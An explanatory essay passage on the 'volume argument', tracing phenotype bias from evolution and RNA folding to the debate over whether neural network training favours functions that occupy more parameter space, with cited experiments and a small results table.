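In evolution, the volume argument concerns the supply of mutants. If a population produces M mutants per generation and a fraction φ of them have a certain phenotype, the median wait for the first one is about

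ln 2 / (Mφ)

With ten mutants per generation, a phenotype takes about 70 generations to appear if one mutant in 1,000 has it, and about 70 million generations if one in a billion does.

*The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) derives this inverse relationship and confirms it in simulations, including some of RNA folding. Differences in how often phenotypes arise can easily outweigh differences in fitness. Suppose the common phenotype has an advantage of 1% and the rare one an advantage of 10%. Each rare mutant is about nine times as likely to take over the population, but common mutants arise a million times as often. A selection theorem about the fittest phenotype would then fail at the third step, because the common phenotype would almost certainly take over first.

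*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that for RNA with 100 bases, the most common shape has over 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the rarest, measured by the number of sequences that fold into it. Sampling sequences at random also predicts very well how often different shapes occur in nature. This is surprising, because random sampling ignores selection and an RNA molecule's shape often matters for its function. The match supports the volume argument, but it doesn't show that selection is unimportant, because selection may still remove molecules that don't work if common shapes can do most of the jobs that cells need.

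### Does training favour functions with more volume?

For neural networks, the volume argument starts from an imaginary training method that repeatedly draws all the weights at random and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. Functions that fill more of parameter space turn up more often. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that these are mostly simple functions, which tend to work well on new data.

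In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training favours the same functions as drawing weights at random. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and counted how often each function appeared. Then they estimated how often random drawing would have produced each function, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The estimates varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the functions that training found most often were generally those with the most volume. The choice of optimiser and batch size made smaller differences. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the design of the network, more than the training method, explains why networks generalise.

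Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, challenged this conclusion by drawing networks at random and keeping those that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks were about 83% accurate on new images, while networks trained by SGD from a standard starting point reached 96.3%. The solutions that SGD prefers must therefore fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data. An earlier study had found no such gap, but Peleg and Hein showed that it had started SGD from unsuitable weights, so training stopped too early.

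Sixteen images is very little data, and the amount matters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses a method from physics to estimate how accurate a typical random network would be with up to 600 training images. The table gives the results for a network with about 76,000 weights, each either 1 or −1.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
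|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrinks by more than half as the amount of data grows, but doesn't disappear. Volume seems to explain more of the result when the data rule out more functions. Nobody knows whether this trend continues in language models, which are larger and whose weights can take more than two values.

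*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also raises a theoretical objection to the strongest version of the argument, in which the chance of reaching a solution depends only on its loss and the initial distribution of the weights. It concludes that this version is probably false for real networks, partly because a noisy search would take unrealistically long to sample the whole space.

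Weaker versions of the argument are hard to test. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that minima which generalise well could each be small and still dominate if there were enough of them, so measuring the size of a few can't disprove the argument. Pakman and colleagues add that how well a minimum generalises depends on the new data, so it can't be a property of volume alone. They think a bias towards simple functions is the more basic explanation.

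Volume may also matter less to a single network than to a population. Biologists had found that the number of genotypes with a given phenotype affects how well populations cope with alternating environments. In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) then trained small networks on two alternating tasks. Across 9,720 runs, the corresponding volume explained about 0.01% of the variation in how close networks came to mastering both tasks, while the share of answers on which the tasks disagreed explained 94%. Skriloff suggests that the difference arises because a population samples many points in a neutral set while a network occupies only one. The experiment was about switching between tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about which solution a network finds first.

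Even if the volume argument is correct, it would predict a network's function better than its mechanism. Mingard and colleagues treated two functions as different only if they labelled a set of test images differently. If every test image contained a box that revealed the label, a network that recognised objects and a network that recognised boxes could give identical labels, and would then count as computing the same function.
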